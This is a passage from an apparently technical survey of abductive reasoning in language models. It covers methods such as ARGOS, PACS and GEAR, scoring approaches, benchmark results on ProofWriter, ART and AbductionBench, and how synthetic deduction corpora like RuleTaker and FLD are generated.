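The system uses two trained versions of T5. The deductive model combines two statements into a conclusion. The abductive model takes a conclusion and one of its premises and generates the missing premise. The search alternates between the two models, reasoning forward from the premises and backward from the goal until the two directions meet. Because the abductive model's proposals can be too general or too specific, it generates up to 40 at each step.

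Sprague and colleagues optionally test each proposed premise with what they call round-trip validation. Given the proposed and known premises, the deductive model must reproduce the original conclusion. They test forward steps in the opposite direction.

A system could complete every proof by assuming the goal itself. Sprague and colleagues found no principled way to exclude that, so they score a system by whether it regenerates the specific premise they removed. A proposal counts if it shares enough words with that premise and a separate model judges that the proposal entails the premise. The table shows how often each system succeeded.

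| System | EntailmentBank, one level | EntailmentBank, four levels | EntailmentBank, full trees | Everyday conduct, full trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward steps only | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backward steps only | 76% | 22% | 37% | 12% |
| Both | 76% | 25% | 39% | 13% |
| Both, with validation | 53% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| Premise written directly, no proof | 73% | 46% | 56% | 21% |

Validation discarded many good proposals, but it improved the proofs that remained. Human judges accepted 87% of the steps in the top-ranked proofs with validation and 53% without it. Of the premises that the automatic score had counted as recovered, the judges found 82% correct with validation and 68% without it, so the recovery rates in the table are somewhat too high.

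The model that wrote the premise directly usually did best, but part of its success came from a shortcut. When Sprague and colleagues retrained it without the goal, so that it had nothing to explain, it still recovered 32% of the missing premises. It had apparently learned which key words tend to be absent when a premise is missing. Even a benchmark without answer options therefore needs a test like the one that gave BERT only the warrants.

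### Restoring common knowledge under a solver's feedback

In the validation step, one language model checks another. A solver is more reliable, but it can use only premises that are written down. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat et al., 2026) presents ARGOS, a method that combines a solver with a language model. The solver derives what follows from the premises, and the language model suggests missing ones.

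Their example comes from a children's worksheet. A passage says that the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, and the question is whether it does so because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. Translated into logic, the passage settles nothing. ARGOS then works in rounds:

1. The solver tests whether the premises, plus any rules added so far, entail the statement or its negation. If they do, the method stops.
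2. Otherwise the language model answers the question five times. If the answers agree strongly enough, the method accepts them. The required agreement falls with each round.
3. If they don't, the method takes one or two facts that the solver has derived and asks the language model what they imply. The model also rates whether the resulting rule is common sense and whether it is relevant. A rule that passes both tests joins the premises, and the next round begins.

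For the fox, the method could add that a white coat reflects the sun and that things that reflect the sun do not absorb it. Another rule extends this from the fox's coat to white in general, and the solver concludes that the statement is false. Unlike the solvers that enumerate hypotheses, ARGOS can introduce terms, such as "reflects", that do not appear in the problem. The missing premises must also determine whether the statement is true, since nobody knows this beforehand as they do in the lamp case.

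To test the method, Cotnareanu and colleagues took common knowledge out of existing problems. They withheld rules from CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, such as "the sister of a woman's daughter is also her daughter." In FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, annotators changed some of the wording so that the solver could no longer connect matching terms. For example, "NBA player" might become "pro basketball player" in one place. QUAIL, a reading test taken largely from web pages, needed no deletions. The table compares ARGOS with a majority vote over 20 answers from the same model.

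| Problems | Llama 3 8B, vote | Llama 3 8B, ARGOS | Llama 3 70B, vote | Llama 3 70B, ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 71% | 81% | 77% | 80% |
| CLUTRR | 69% | 76% | 69% | 78% |
| QUAIL | 68% | 82% | 75% | 80% |

The CLUTRR gains are the most convincing, because that test has 1,000 problems and the added rules never changed a problem's correct answer. FOLIO has only 108 problems, so the larger model's gain amounts to about three questions. ARGOS made little difference on simpler tests, where the vote already scored above 90%. The method needs a model's output probabilities, which ruled out closed models, so the results don't cover the strongest systems.

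The solver also contributes less than the design suggests. When it had to settle every question without the language model's votes, accuracy with the 8B model fell from 76% to 72% on CLUTRR and from 81% to 59% on FOLIO, which is below the plain vote. On problems in freer language, the added rules seem to help mainly by improving the language model's prompt.

### What general knowledge adds and what it costs

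When the theory is written out, a hypothesis usually recombines terms the theory already contains. But nothing in Carl's story mentions the shop's stock, so a model that writes the explanation has to supply that idea. Supplying a new idea is closer to what Peirce meant by abduction than finding "Dave is smart" among 28 possible facts. Knowledge of the world also matters. Cotnareanu and colleagues left ProofWriter out of their tests because its rules, such as "all red things are rough", don't follow common sense.

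When premises are left unstated, no program can confirm the answer, because annotators supply most of the theory from their own background knowledge. One of ART's stories has Jenny come home to a mess after leaving a window open, and the best explanation is that a thief got into the house. *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* (2023) points out that this explanation works only if "the house" is Jenny's. Annotators who fill in different premises may choose different answers even if they all reason well. In ARGOS, the solver can confirm that a new rule completes the proof, but the language model judges whether the rule is true. A human review of 50 suggested rules found that the model had classified 76% of them correctly as common sense or not.

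ARGOS also assumes that common sense is the same for everyone and consistent with the premises. Under that assumption, two sets of added rules can never give opposite answers, because adding both would produce a contradiction. The same research group dropped the assumption in a later method, PACS. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (Cotnareanu, Roverato et al., 2026) gives the example of a birthday invitation that doesn't mention gifts, where reasonable people can disagree about whether to bring one. PACS therefore estimates the share of people whose beliefs, added to the premises, entail the statement, and answers "true" if that share is above half. It has a language model build many different completions, uses a solver to guide the search and takes a majority vote over the conclusions.

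On FOLIO with Llama 3.3 70B, PACS scored 88% and ARGOS scored 80%. But the "people" are samples from a single language model, and each benchmark question has only one correct answer, so the result doesn't show that the estimated shares match real disagreement. ProofWriter's omission of "Dave is white" was found because anyone can check the rules, whereas a comparable omission in ART would only be a difference of opinion.

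## How answers are scored and what current models score

Two 2026 studies by the same first author had language models write the missing event in stories from ART. In the survey by Salimi and colleagues, the weakest of eleven models wrote an acceptable event 65% of the time. In the later *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), eight newer models averaged 38%. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. The survey accepted any event that plausibly connected the two observations, while *AbductionBench* required the same event as the reference answer.

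### Comparing an answer with a gold answer

Exact match is the strictest method. An answer is right only if it is the same as the gold answer. If the gold answer is a set, the model must give every member and nothing else. Set F1 gives partial credit. If P is the set of statements that the model proposes and G is the gold set, then

F1 = 2 × |P ∩ G| ÷ (|P| + |G|)

where the bars count the members of a set. In the ProofWriter question about why Dave is rough, the gold list omits the valid answer "Dave is white". A model that gives all three valid facts scores 0 on exact match and 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8 on F1. A model that gives only the two listed facts scores 1 on both. F1 therefore shrinks the penalty for a correct answer but does not remove it.

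The highest possible F1 can also be below 1. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues had models name exactly three diagnoses for each medical case in DDXPlus, although some cases have fewer than three gold diagnoses. For a case with only one gold diagnosis, the best possible F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5.

Other scores give credit for partly matching sentences. Token F1 applies the same formula to words, and character similarity depends on how many single-character edits would turn one sentence into the other. "The squirrel is kind" shares three of its four words with "The squirrel is smart", so its token F1 is 75% even though it names the wrong attribute. On AbductionRules, the smallest model in the survey, Qwen2.5 3B, gave the right fact 20.0% of the time but had a token F1 of 73.6%. Its wrong answers must have averaged about 67%, mostly because they repeated the form of the correct sentence.

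When the reference answer is free text, researchers often measure how similar the model's text is to it. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can count as matches. These measures do not track the quality of an explanation well. On ART, GPT-5.4 scored lower than Qwen2.5 7B on ROUGE-L, 19.7 against 21.7, but a language model judge rated GPT-5.4's explanations better than the human reference 71% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen's.

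The mismatch is larger on UNcommonsense, where the model explains an unlikely outcome, such as a terrible dancer whose friends keep inviting him out. All eleven models had BERTScores between 87.9 and 89.9, but their win rates against human explanations ranged from 16.5% to 84.0%. The two models with the lowest BERTScores, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4, had the highest win rates.

### Checking an answer with a solver

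For formal problems, a program can test the answer itself. A full solver check tests whether T and H together entail O, whether T and H are consistent, and whether H is non-trivial, meaning that it does more than restate O. A bare entailment check performs only the first test. The methods give different results on four answers to the question of why the light is on.

| Answer | Exact match with gold C | Bare entailment check | Full solver check |
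|---|---|---|---|
| C, the bulb works | right | right | right |
| D, someone has fitted a new bulb | wrong | right | right |
| Q, the light is on | wrong | right | wrong: restates the observation |
| ¬A, the switch is off | wrong | right | wrong: contradicts the theory |

Exact match rejects D, which is a proper explanation. The bare check accepts everything in the table. It accepts "the switch is off" because adding that statement makes the theory contradictory, and a contradictory theory entails every statement. Only the full check separates C and D from the other two.

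Non-triviality is the hardest of the three tests to define. A program that rejects only Q still accepts "if the switch is on, the light is on". Allowing only facts as hypotheses excludes that rule but not "the bulb works and the wall is green", which a minimality test would reject. For hidden rules, restatements can take many forms, so pass or fail is too coarse. Batzoglou therefore also compares the number of exceptions with a bound that a solver computes.

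A solver must also be given the answer in a formal language. If a model writes "there's a fresh bulb in there", a person or program has to recognise it as D. Benchmarks therefore require a fixed sentence form, but they may then mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording.

### Using a language model as judge

For most free-text answers in AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues used a language model as the judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which can compare meanings rather than only words. The judge compares each answer with the reference explanation and scores it 1 if both give the same cause, and 0 otherwise. Paraphrases and different levels of detail are acceptable, but a different cause scores 0 even if it is plausible, such as a sprinkler when the reference explanation for wet shoes is rain. The instructions don't make clear how to score D, because a new bulb could count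 as either a more detailed version of "the bulb works" or a different cause.

For the main ART score in the survey by Salimi and colleagues, the judge decided whether the proposed event validly connected the two observations, without using a reference answer. This method can accept different explanations, such as rain or a sprinkler, but the standard is easy to meet. GPT-5.4 passed 94.0% of the time, and on e-CARE, a set of questions about causes, even the 3-billion-parameter model passed 79.6%.

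Either kind of judge can make mistakes, so its verdicts need to be checked against people's. Salimi and colleagues reviewed random samples of the AbductionBench verdicts and revised the prompts, but they did not systematically measure how often the judge was right. An older experiment shows why that measurement matters. GPT-3.5 had to choose the better of two explanations, one supporting the right answer to a question and one supporting the wrong answer. Across six sets of questions and explanations, it chose the right one between 43% and 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, while human judges did so 90% to 100% of the time. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current judges, so these results are only weak evidence about gpt-oss-120b.

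### Scores that need no gold answer

The GPT-3.5 experiment comes from *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Dalal, Valentino and colleagues looked for an alternative to such judges. They used questions that offer two possible causes or effects of an event. For each option, a language model wrote an explanation as a series of if–then steps. Their method, IBE-Eval, computes five features of each explanation and picks the option whose explanation scores higher. The table shows how often each feature alone picked the right option across the same six sets.

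| Feature | What it measures | Right option |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether a logic program can derive the conclusion from the premise and the steps | 51–55% |
| Proof depth | how many rules the derivation uses (fewer is better) | 53–67% |
| Concept drift | how many nouns the explanation adds (fewer is better) | 57–67% |
| Coherence | how strongly each "if" part supports its "then" part, as rated by another model | 56–66% |
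| Linguistic uncertainty | how much the explanation hedges (less is better) | 56–70% |
| All five, weighted by a regression | | 70–77% |

IBE-Eval's consistency criterion is an entailment check, and it performed barely better than guessing. The models could add whatever premises they needed, so they produced valid derivations for wrong options about as often as for right ones. Derivations for wrong options used about 6% more proof steps and 10% more new concepts. Dalal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.64 between the combined score and human preferences, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5 as judge. The human judges were the researchers themselves.

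None of the features tests whether an explanation is true, and a false explanation can still be short and orderly. The uncertainty feature also works only as long as models hedge more when their explanations are weak, so a model trained to raise its IBE-Eval score could do so by leaving out words like "probably".

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, score a set of hypotheses rather than a single one. Each observation is an input with its output, and each hypothesis is a program that turns inputs into outputs. GEAR has three criteria:

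- Consistency is whether the program reproduces every observed output. This again corresponds to entailment in the formal definition.
- Generalizability is the share of a fixed sample of inputs for which the program gives any output.
- Diversity is how much the programs' predictions differ. One measure, γ, is the average number of distinct predictions per input. The other, β, takes each pair of programs and finds the share of their combined predictions that they do not have in common, then averages over the pairs.

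Suppose the sample inputs are 0, 1 and 2. One program returns 1, 2 and 3, and another returns 1, 2 and 2. Together they produce four distinct input-output pairs for three inputs, so γ = 4/3. Two of the four pairs are not shared, so β = 1/2. If the programs always agreed, γ would be 1 and β would be 0.

Generalizability rewards hypotheses that claim more. If the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give 1, a table of these three cases fits them but predicts nothing else. "Reverse the digits" covers all whole numbers, "divide the number by itself" covers every number except zero, and "always 1" covers everything, so it ranks highest. He and colleagues take this preference from Karl Popper, who valued theories that more observations could refute. In the lamp example, generalizability would favour D over C, because D answers both "does the bulb work?" and "has someone fitted a new one?", while C answers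 only the first. Preferring the least presumptive explanation would rank C above D. Generalizability made little difference in the GEAR experiments, since the hypotheses that fitted the observations covered about 95% of the inputs on average.

The experiments used four sets of puzzles about grids, lists and objects that switch on a machine. Nine models received one to four observations per problem and kept proposing programs as hypotheses until three had failed. A program failed if it did not run, contradicted an observation or mostly repeated earlier predictions. The models wrote 50,340 hypotheses for 1,500 problems, and 17,835 (35%) fitted the observations. The rate was about 20% for models with about 70 billion parameters. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini did best. Larger open models were not clearly more diverse, and Llama 3.3 70B had a lower β than Gemma 2 9B.

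He and colleagues also used these hypotheses to criticise gold answers. They took the ones that fitted the initial observations and tested them against up to four hidden cases, as existing benchmarks do. They concluded that such benchmarks mark around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses wrong. This figure needs care, because a hidden case is new evidence. A program that fails it was a reasonable guess that turned out false, whereas nothing in the lamp example counts against D. The problems also showed models as few as one observation, which leaves more room for wrong guesses. A more telling result is that hypotheses still disagreed after passing four hidden cases, making about 1.5 distinct predictions per input in the puzzles about the machine.

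GEAR's criteria can also serve as training signals, since a program can compute them for any number of hypotheses. He et al. trained three small models to prefer hypotheses that ran, fitted the observations and added diversity. After training, Llama 3.1 8B's top hypothesis solved 3.5% of new problems, up from 0%. Much of this gain may reflect formatting, as the share of its answers that followed instructions rose from 15% to 97%.

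GEAR is hard to apply to ordinary language because nobody can run a hypothesis like "the cashier was rude" on a list of inputs. A language model would have to work out what each hypothesis predicts and whether two predictions mean the same thing, so the evaluation would again depend on a judge.

### The survey's results on missing facts

In their survey, Salimi and colleagues gave every model the same instructions for a given task. The three formal tasks used 250 items from AbductionRules, 250 from NeuLR and 400 from ProofWriter, and their instructions contained no solved examples. The table shows six of the eleven models.

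| Model | AbductionRules | NeuLR | ProofWriter, exact set | ProofWriter, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.8% | 43.2% | 9.7% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% | 42.8% | 7.5% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.4% | 45.6% | 5.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 52.4% | 14.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 70.8% | 21.5% | 61.6% |

One model's scores range from 99.6% to 21.5% across the three tasks, even though all three require finding facts that would complete a proof. AbductionRules has one gold fact and one missing step. NeuLR also has one gold fact, but the proof may take five steps, and its random strings are easy to miscopy.

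A ProofWriter answer must include every valid fact, so a model that finds each fact independently 80% of the time completes a list of three only 51% of the time. The lists tend to grow with the length of the proof, because the intermediate conclusions leading to the observation are often answers too. Salimi and colleagues chose 80 questions at each depth from one to five, so two fifths had a depth of four or five, whereas only about 5% of the gold facts in the original test set needed proofs that long. GPT-5.4's F1 is almost three times its exact score, so many of its lists were partly right.

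The gold lists may account for some of the remaining errors. They follow Datalog, which applies rules in one direction only, and at least one printed list is incomplete. The T5-11B model that Tafjord and colleagues trained on such lists in 2020 found 78% of the gold facts even at five steps, while GPT-5.4's F1 over all depths was 61.6%. T5 is very unlikely to reason better than GPT-5.4 in general, but in training it learned both this kind of problem and which answers the lists include. Running a theorem prover on every fact that GPT-5.4 proposed and the gold list lacks would measure how much the lists matter. Until someone does this, 21.5% is a lower bound on the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered with a complete and correct list, apart from any questions where it repeated a list's omission.

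### What AbductionBench adds

AbductionBench covers 27 datasets in ten areas, including medicine, detective stories, software faults and formal logic. Salimi and colleagues drew 50 records from each. For the 21 datasets that supply all the evidence at once, each model answered three times with a direct prompt and three times with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for written reasoning before the answer.

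Models scored much higher when choosing explanations than when writing them. Averaged over all models and both prompts, accuracy fell from choosing to writing by nearly half or more, from 84.5% to 38.2% on ART and from 82.8% to 47.5% on e-CARE. When writing, models had no options to choose from and also had to match a single reference answer, so the drop cannot be attributed to either difference alone. In the survey, which accepted any valid event, GPT-5.4 scored 87.2% when choosing and 94.0% when writing.

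The survey's medical cases are a fairer test of generation. GPT-5.4 had the correct diagnosis in its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked a list of candidates, and 63.0% of the time when it had to name three diagnoses itself, although the judge for the open version accepted only exactly the same disease. This is good evidence that giving the model candidates helps a great deal.

AbductionBench includes Jev, a commercial decision model that returns a choice with probabilities and no text. Jev scored 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE, close to the best language models. On long detective stories, where clues are scattered, it scored 36.0%, while the best language model scored 73.3%.

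The three formal rows below show both prompts. AbductionBench scores ProofWriter and UniADILR by exact match and NeuLR with the judge. In UniADILR, unlike the other two, the model picks out supporting sentences already in the prompt.

| Model | NeuLR, direct | NeuLR, reasoning | ProofWriter, direct | ProofWriter, reasoning | UniADILR, direct | UniADILR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 58.7% | 64.7% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 42.7% | 33.3% |
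| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 68.7% | 66.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.0% | 70.7% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 64.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 52.7% | 66.7% | 34.0% | 59.3% | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 30.0% | 64.0% | 39.3% | 17.3% | 40.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.0% | 62.0% | 15.3% | 52.7% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 16.0% | 52.0% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 3.3% | 37.3% | 7.3% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 3.3% |

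Written reasoning helped seven of the eight models on NeuLR and seven on ProofWriter, which makes sense for tasks that require applying several rules in sequence. It helped small models most. On UniADILR it hurt five of the eight. It also hurt on some open-ended tasks, such as proposing mechanisms for findings in materials science, where GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 76.7% to 64.7%. When models did reason in writing, longer reasoning tended to go with lower accuracy. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 78.5% with two reasoning steps and 53.1% with eight. Harder questions probably lead to longer reasoning, though, so the length may not cause the errors.

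On ProofWriter, the small Gemma-4-E2B surprisingly beat GPT-5.6-Luna by almost 13 points when both used reasoning. Chance could produce such a gap, because a score near 50% on 50 records has a standard error of about seven points. The margins printed in AbductionBench understate this uncertainty because they show only how much three answers to the same questions varied. The Qwen models also failed to complete many of the reasoning runs, and their scores cover only the completed ones. Qwen-3.5-27B's 59.3% on ProofWriter, with a printed margin of 23.1 points, is therefore too unreliable to rank the model.

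AthenaBench tests whether a model gives up a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it, which a single answer cannot show. The model has to name the group behind a cyberattack while evidence arrives over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. It moved from a wrong answer to the right one in only 7 runs, and from right to wrong in 2. These results bear on Woods's complaint that filling a gap in a proof does not show whether the reasoner holds the result as a guess. They are only suggestive, because Salimi and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning for these runs or set it to the minimum, and because a profile of the attacker may arrive early, leaving less reason to revise later.

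Neither study tested the strongest public models of December 2026, and scores have been rising quickly. On ProofWriter, GPT-5.4's F1 was 27 points higher than GPT-4o's. The survey's best model scored below the average person on all four selection tasks with human scores, including the True Detective stories, where it scored 42.9% and people averaged 47.0%. The best model in AbductionBench later reached 73.3% on a sample of the same stories and 94.0% on ART, where the human score is 91.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model with a score on any benchmark discussed so far, solved all 336 DeFAb problems. Simple symbolic programs also solved them, so this result does not show how such a model would do on ProofWriter's full lists.

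### Is abduction harder than deduction for language models?

Luo and colleagues found abduction easier than deduction and induction, but most later studies found it harder than deduction. The studies differ in how much they kept the same between the abduction and deduction tasks.

| Comparison | The same in both tasks | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, NeuLR | models, meaningless words | source puzzles, proof length, form of answer | deduction far ahead |
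| Salimi and colleagues, pooled results | models and prompting or training method | datasets, form of answer, chance level | medians of 80.0% and 42.5% |
| Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues, checking claims | models, type of task | claims, completeness of the evidence | deduction ahead |
| Abe and colleagues, syllogisms | models, terms, answer options, number of items | direction of inference | deduction ahead |

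The NeuLR comparison is weak evidence about inference itself, because its deductive and abductive items differ in the form of the answer as well as in source and proof length. In a typical deductive item, the model looks up which group an individual belongs to and copies from the text what that group fears, whereas the abductive item requires a new sentence. ChatGPT did far better at deduction than at abduction on NeuLR. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024) says of the same research that ChatGPT "performs worse in deductive and inductive settings", but that remark compares ChatGPT with other chatbots.

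The pooled medians mix even more formats. The deductive side includes RuleTaker's yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right about half the time, while the abductive side includes ProofWriter's lists, where a guess is almost never right. Induction had the lowest median, 28.8%, but it too came from different datasets. Claim checking is closer to a fair comparison because models perform a similar task throughout. But the abductive claims are the ones with incomplete evidence, and people may also find such claims harder to settle.

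The matched syllogisms are the best-controlled comparison, and much of the difficulty they show comes from the half of the items whose right answer is "neither". GPT-4, given no examples, recognised none of these items in abduction but 44% of them in deduction, which accounts for almost three quarters of its overall 31-point gap between the two tasks.

Given eight examples, Llama-3-70B did worse on abduction than on deduction overall only because it recognised fewer of the "neither" items, 63% in abduction against 86% in deduction. It found the explanation in 88% of the abductive items that had one, and the conclusion in 83% of the corresponding deductive items. GPT-4 with examples, by contrast, scored 55% on abductive items with an explanation and 97% on their deductive counterparts. Both models are old and were limited to ten tokens per reply, so these results don't show how current models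 compare.

In theory, abduction should be harder when the model must produce the hypothesis, because it has to search as well as deduce. The syllogism test removes most of that search by listing the options, and the remaining difficulty is largely in noticing when none of them explains the observation. AbductionRules keeps the search small with one-step answers, and GPT-5.4 makes almost no mistakes on it. A fair test of the search itself would build deduction and abduction tasks from the same proofs, hiding the conclusion in one and a premise in the other, and use a solver to check open answers to both.

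## How deduction corpora are generated from proof rules

Programs that generate deduction problems by the hundred thousand can supply the proofs for both deduction and abduction tasks. Some generate random facts and rules, then derive what follows. Others build a proof first and present its leaves as the facts. This second method gives far more control over the proof but less information about what else the facts entail.

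### Random theories with a solver run afterwards

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, the set of deduction problems that ProofWriter later adapted. A program generates each theory by picking a few names and attributes and combining them at random into up to 16 facts and a handful of rules, each with one or two conditions. It then derives everything that follows, layer by layer, and records the proofs. In one theory, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, so it follows in two steps that Bob is green. The program generated the theory without a target chain, then found this one among the consequences and turned it into a question.

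To get a question that needs three steps, the program generates theories until one contains a three-step inference, and discards the rest. Deep chains are rare because several random rules have to link up, and RuleTaker's questions stop at five steps. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) abandoned this method in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* because an external solver did not let them choose the rules of inference or set the depth of a proof and the number of its leaves.

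Random theories also tend to be easy. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, note that a well-known procedure answers questions like the one about Bob in linear time, and that RuleTaker covers only the easiest deduction problems. They found harder ones by varying the ratio of constraints to variables, because random problems are hardest near the ratio where they switch from mostly consistent to mostly contradictory. RuleTaker's low difficulty may help explain why RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached 99% on it, and why a version trained on proofs of up to three steps still answered 97.6% of five-step questions correctly.

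Deriving every consequence of a theory has a clear advantage, since it also gives the program a complete list of what does not follow.

### Growing the proof first

Morishita and colleagues reversed the order for FLD. Their program starts from a list of inference rules, by default a set for first-order logic that they call "the axioms". One of these rules, modus ponens, derives G from F and F → G, where F and G can be any formulas. Another derives F ∧ G from F and G.

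The program begins with forward deduction, picking a rule at random and making a small tree with the rule's conclusion as root and its premises as leaves. It then picks another rule with a premise that matches the root and joins it on, so that the new rule's conclusion becomes the root. It repeats this until the tree is deep enough. In backward deduction, the program picks a random leaf and joins on a rule whose conclusion matches it, so that the rule's premises become new leaves.

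The lamp proof could arise in four steps:

1. Modus ponens derives B from A and A → B.
2. A forward step joins B with a new leaf, C, to give B ∧ C.
3. Another forward step joins B ∧ C with the new leaf B ∧ C → Q to give Q.
4. A backward step picks the leaf C and derives it from D and D → C.

```
Q
├── B ∧ C → Q
└── B ∧ C
    ├── B
    │   ├── A
    │   └── A → B
    └── C
        ├── D
        └── D → C
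```

The letters are placeholders until the structure is complete. The program then replaces each letter with a basic statement or a random combination of up to three such statements, such as ¬E ∧ G. If that combination replaced A, the first step would infer B from ¬E ∧ G and (¬E ∧ G) → B, which is the same inference with longer formulas.

Next, the program adds distractors, up to about 20 of them. Some resemble a true fact in logical form, such as B ∧ Q → C for the fact B ∧ C → Q. The program makes others by replacing one word in a finished sentence. It also generates a second proof tree, whose conclusion is unrelated to the question, and uses its leaves as distractors.

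Finally it translates the formulas into English. Each kind of formula has several templates, such as "If A, then B" and "A leads to B", and templates can sit inside one another. The basic statements are random combinations of words, because real sentences about lamps would let a model answer from what it knows about lamps. With invented content and one distractor, the lamp proof might become:

1. An earthquake occurs. (A)
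2. An earthquake leads to the end of the year. (A → B)
3. If the year ends and the hamburger answers, the lodger exits. (B ∧ C → Q)
4. When Peter runs, the hamburger answers. (D → C)
5. Peter runs. (D)
6. If the year ends and the lodger exits, the hamburger answers. (distractor)

The hypothesis, meaning the statement to prove or disprove, is "The lodger exits". In abduction, this statement would be the observation. The model must write a proof, citing facts by number, and then give one of three answers. For a "proved" item, the hypothesis is the root of the tree. For a "disproved" item, the hypothesis is the root's negation, "The lodger does not exit", which the same proof refutes.

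For an "unknown" item, the program randomly drops some leaves of the tree from the facts, so that the hypothesis can be neither proved nor disproved. If it drops fact 5, only the original lamp theory and the distractor remain, and nothing about the lodger can be proved or disproved from them. The dropped leaf is the kind of missing premise that abduction tries to infer.

Dropping a leaf has this effect only if no other proof of the hypothesis remains. If a distractor happened to state that the hamburger answers, the hypothesis would still follow without fact 5. Growing a tree guarantees that the planned proof exists, but it does not exclude others. FLD's first version contained items whose facts supported both "proved" and "disproved". Morishita and colleagues fixed this in a second version, and proof accuracy, which counts an answer only if both the label and the proof are right, rose from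 66.4% to 75.8% for a T5 model trained on the corpus.

### Why the axioms, and where the argument stops

RuleTaker's proofs use two inference rules, both for applying an "if … then" statement. FLD's default set has 13. Morishita and colleagues chose them because Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930 implies that steps from such a set can reproduce every valid inference in first-order logic. A model that has mastered these rules can therefore, in principle, reproduce any other rule. For example, using only these rules, it can derive F → H from F → G and G → H by assuming F, applying modus ponens to get G, applying it again to get H, and then withdrawing the assumption to conclude F → H.

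Some of these proofs cannot be built with RuleTaker's rules. One FLD item, written with random vocabulary, uses proof by contradiction to show that "the factotum" does not tinge. The proof assumes that the factotum tinges, then derives both that "the balbriggan" is a Zinzendorf and that it is not.

The theorem shows that a proof exists, but a model may still fail to find it, and proofs built from small steps are long. A syllogism that a person does in one step takes three here, or more if the premises first have to be separated from an "and". Morishita and colleagues estimate very roughly that the number of possible trees grows as 𝒜ᵈ, where 𝒜 is the number of rules to choose from at each level and d is the depth. At a depth of eight, 𝒜 = 2, as in RuleTaker, gives 256 possible trees, and 𝒜 = 10, roughly the value for FLD, gives 100 million.

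The proof accuracy of T5, trained and tested on proofs up to eight levels deep, is consistent with this estimate:

| Depth of proof | "If … then" rules only | Axioms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 95.9% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 23.7% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 1.2% |

These figures come from the first version of the corpus, whose contradictory items lowered the scores somewhat. But those items could hardly account for the collapse in scores between depths two and five, and training on deeper trees did little to prevent it.

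### What carries over from one corpus to another

To test whether learning the axioms helps with other rules, Morishita and colleagues trained T5 on one corpus, tuned it on 300 examples from another and measured its proof accuracy on the second. They used three versions of FLD that differ in their rules: the axioms, "if … then" rules only, and a set of hand-picked rules for critical thinking. The table shows four of the six test corpora. The last column averages accuracy over all the test corpora except the one used for training.

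| Trained on | RuleTaker | Hand-written birds and circuits | Critical-thinking rules | Axioms | Average on other corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beforehand | 70.1% | 56.1% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 62.6% |
| RuleTaker | 92.4% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 54.5% | 75.7% |
| "If … then" rules | 76.2% | 75.2% | 87.8% | 67.9% | 76.1% |
| Critical-thinking rules | 74.4% | 79.4% | 94.0% | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| Axioms | 76.7% | 85.0% | 93.6% | 79.1% | 81.8% |

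Training on the axioms transferred best overall, and it nearly matched direct training on the critical-thinking rules. Training on RuleTaker did not improve results on the axioms. It was slightly better than training on the axioms for the hand-written theories, though, which use the same kind of rule as RuleTaker. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

The advantage disappeared on EntailmentBank, whose human-written proofs have looser steps. On its first task, T5 built a fully correct proof for 36.8% of questions without prior training on either corpus, 39.4% after training on RuleTaker and 39.2% after training on FLD. Morishita and colleagues suggest that real arguments need coarse steps, and that a model trained on the axioms can express these only through long proofs, which it cannot yet build.

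They also varied the other modules. On problems with distractors, a model trained without them scored 56.7%, against 66.8% for one trained with them. Compound formulas made about twice as much difference. On problems that had them, a model trained only on simple formulas scored 46.0%, against 66.8% for one trained on compound ones. Varying the wording made almost no difference, probably because T5 had already been trained on ordinary text containing many ways of saying "if".

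### FLD×2

*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) sets out four design principles and presents a larger corpus, FLD×2, based on them.

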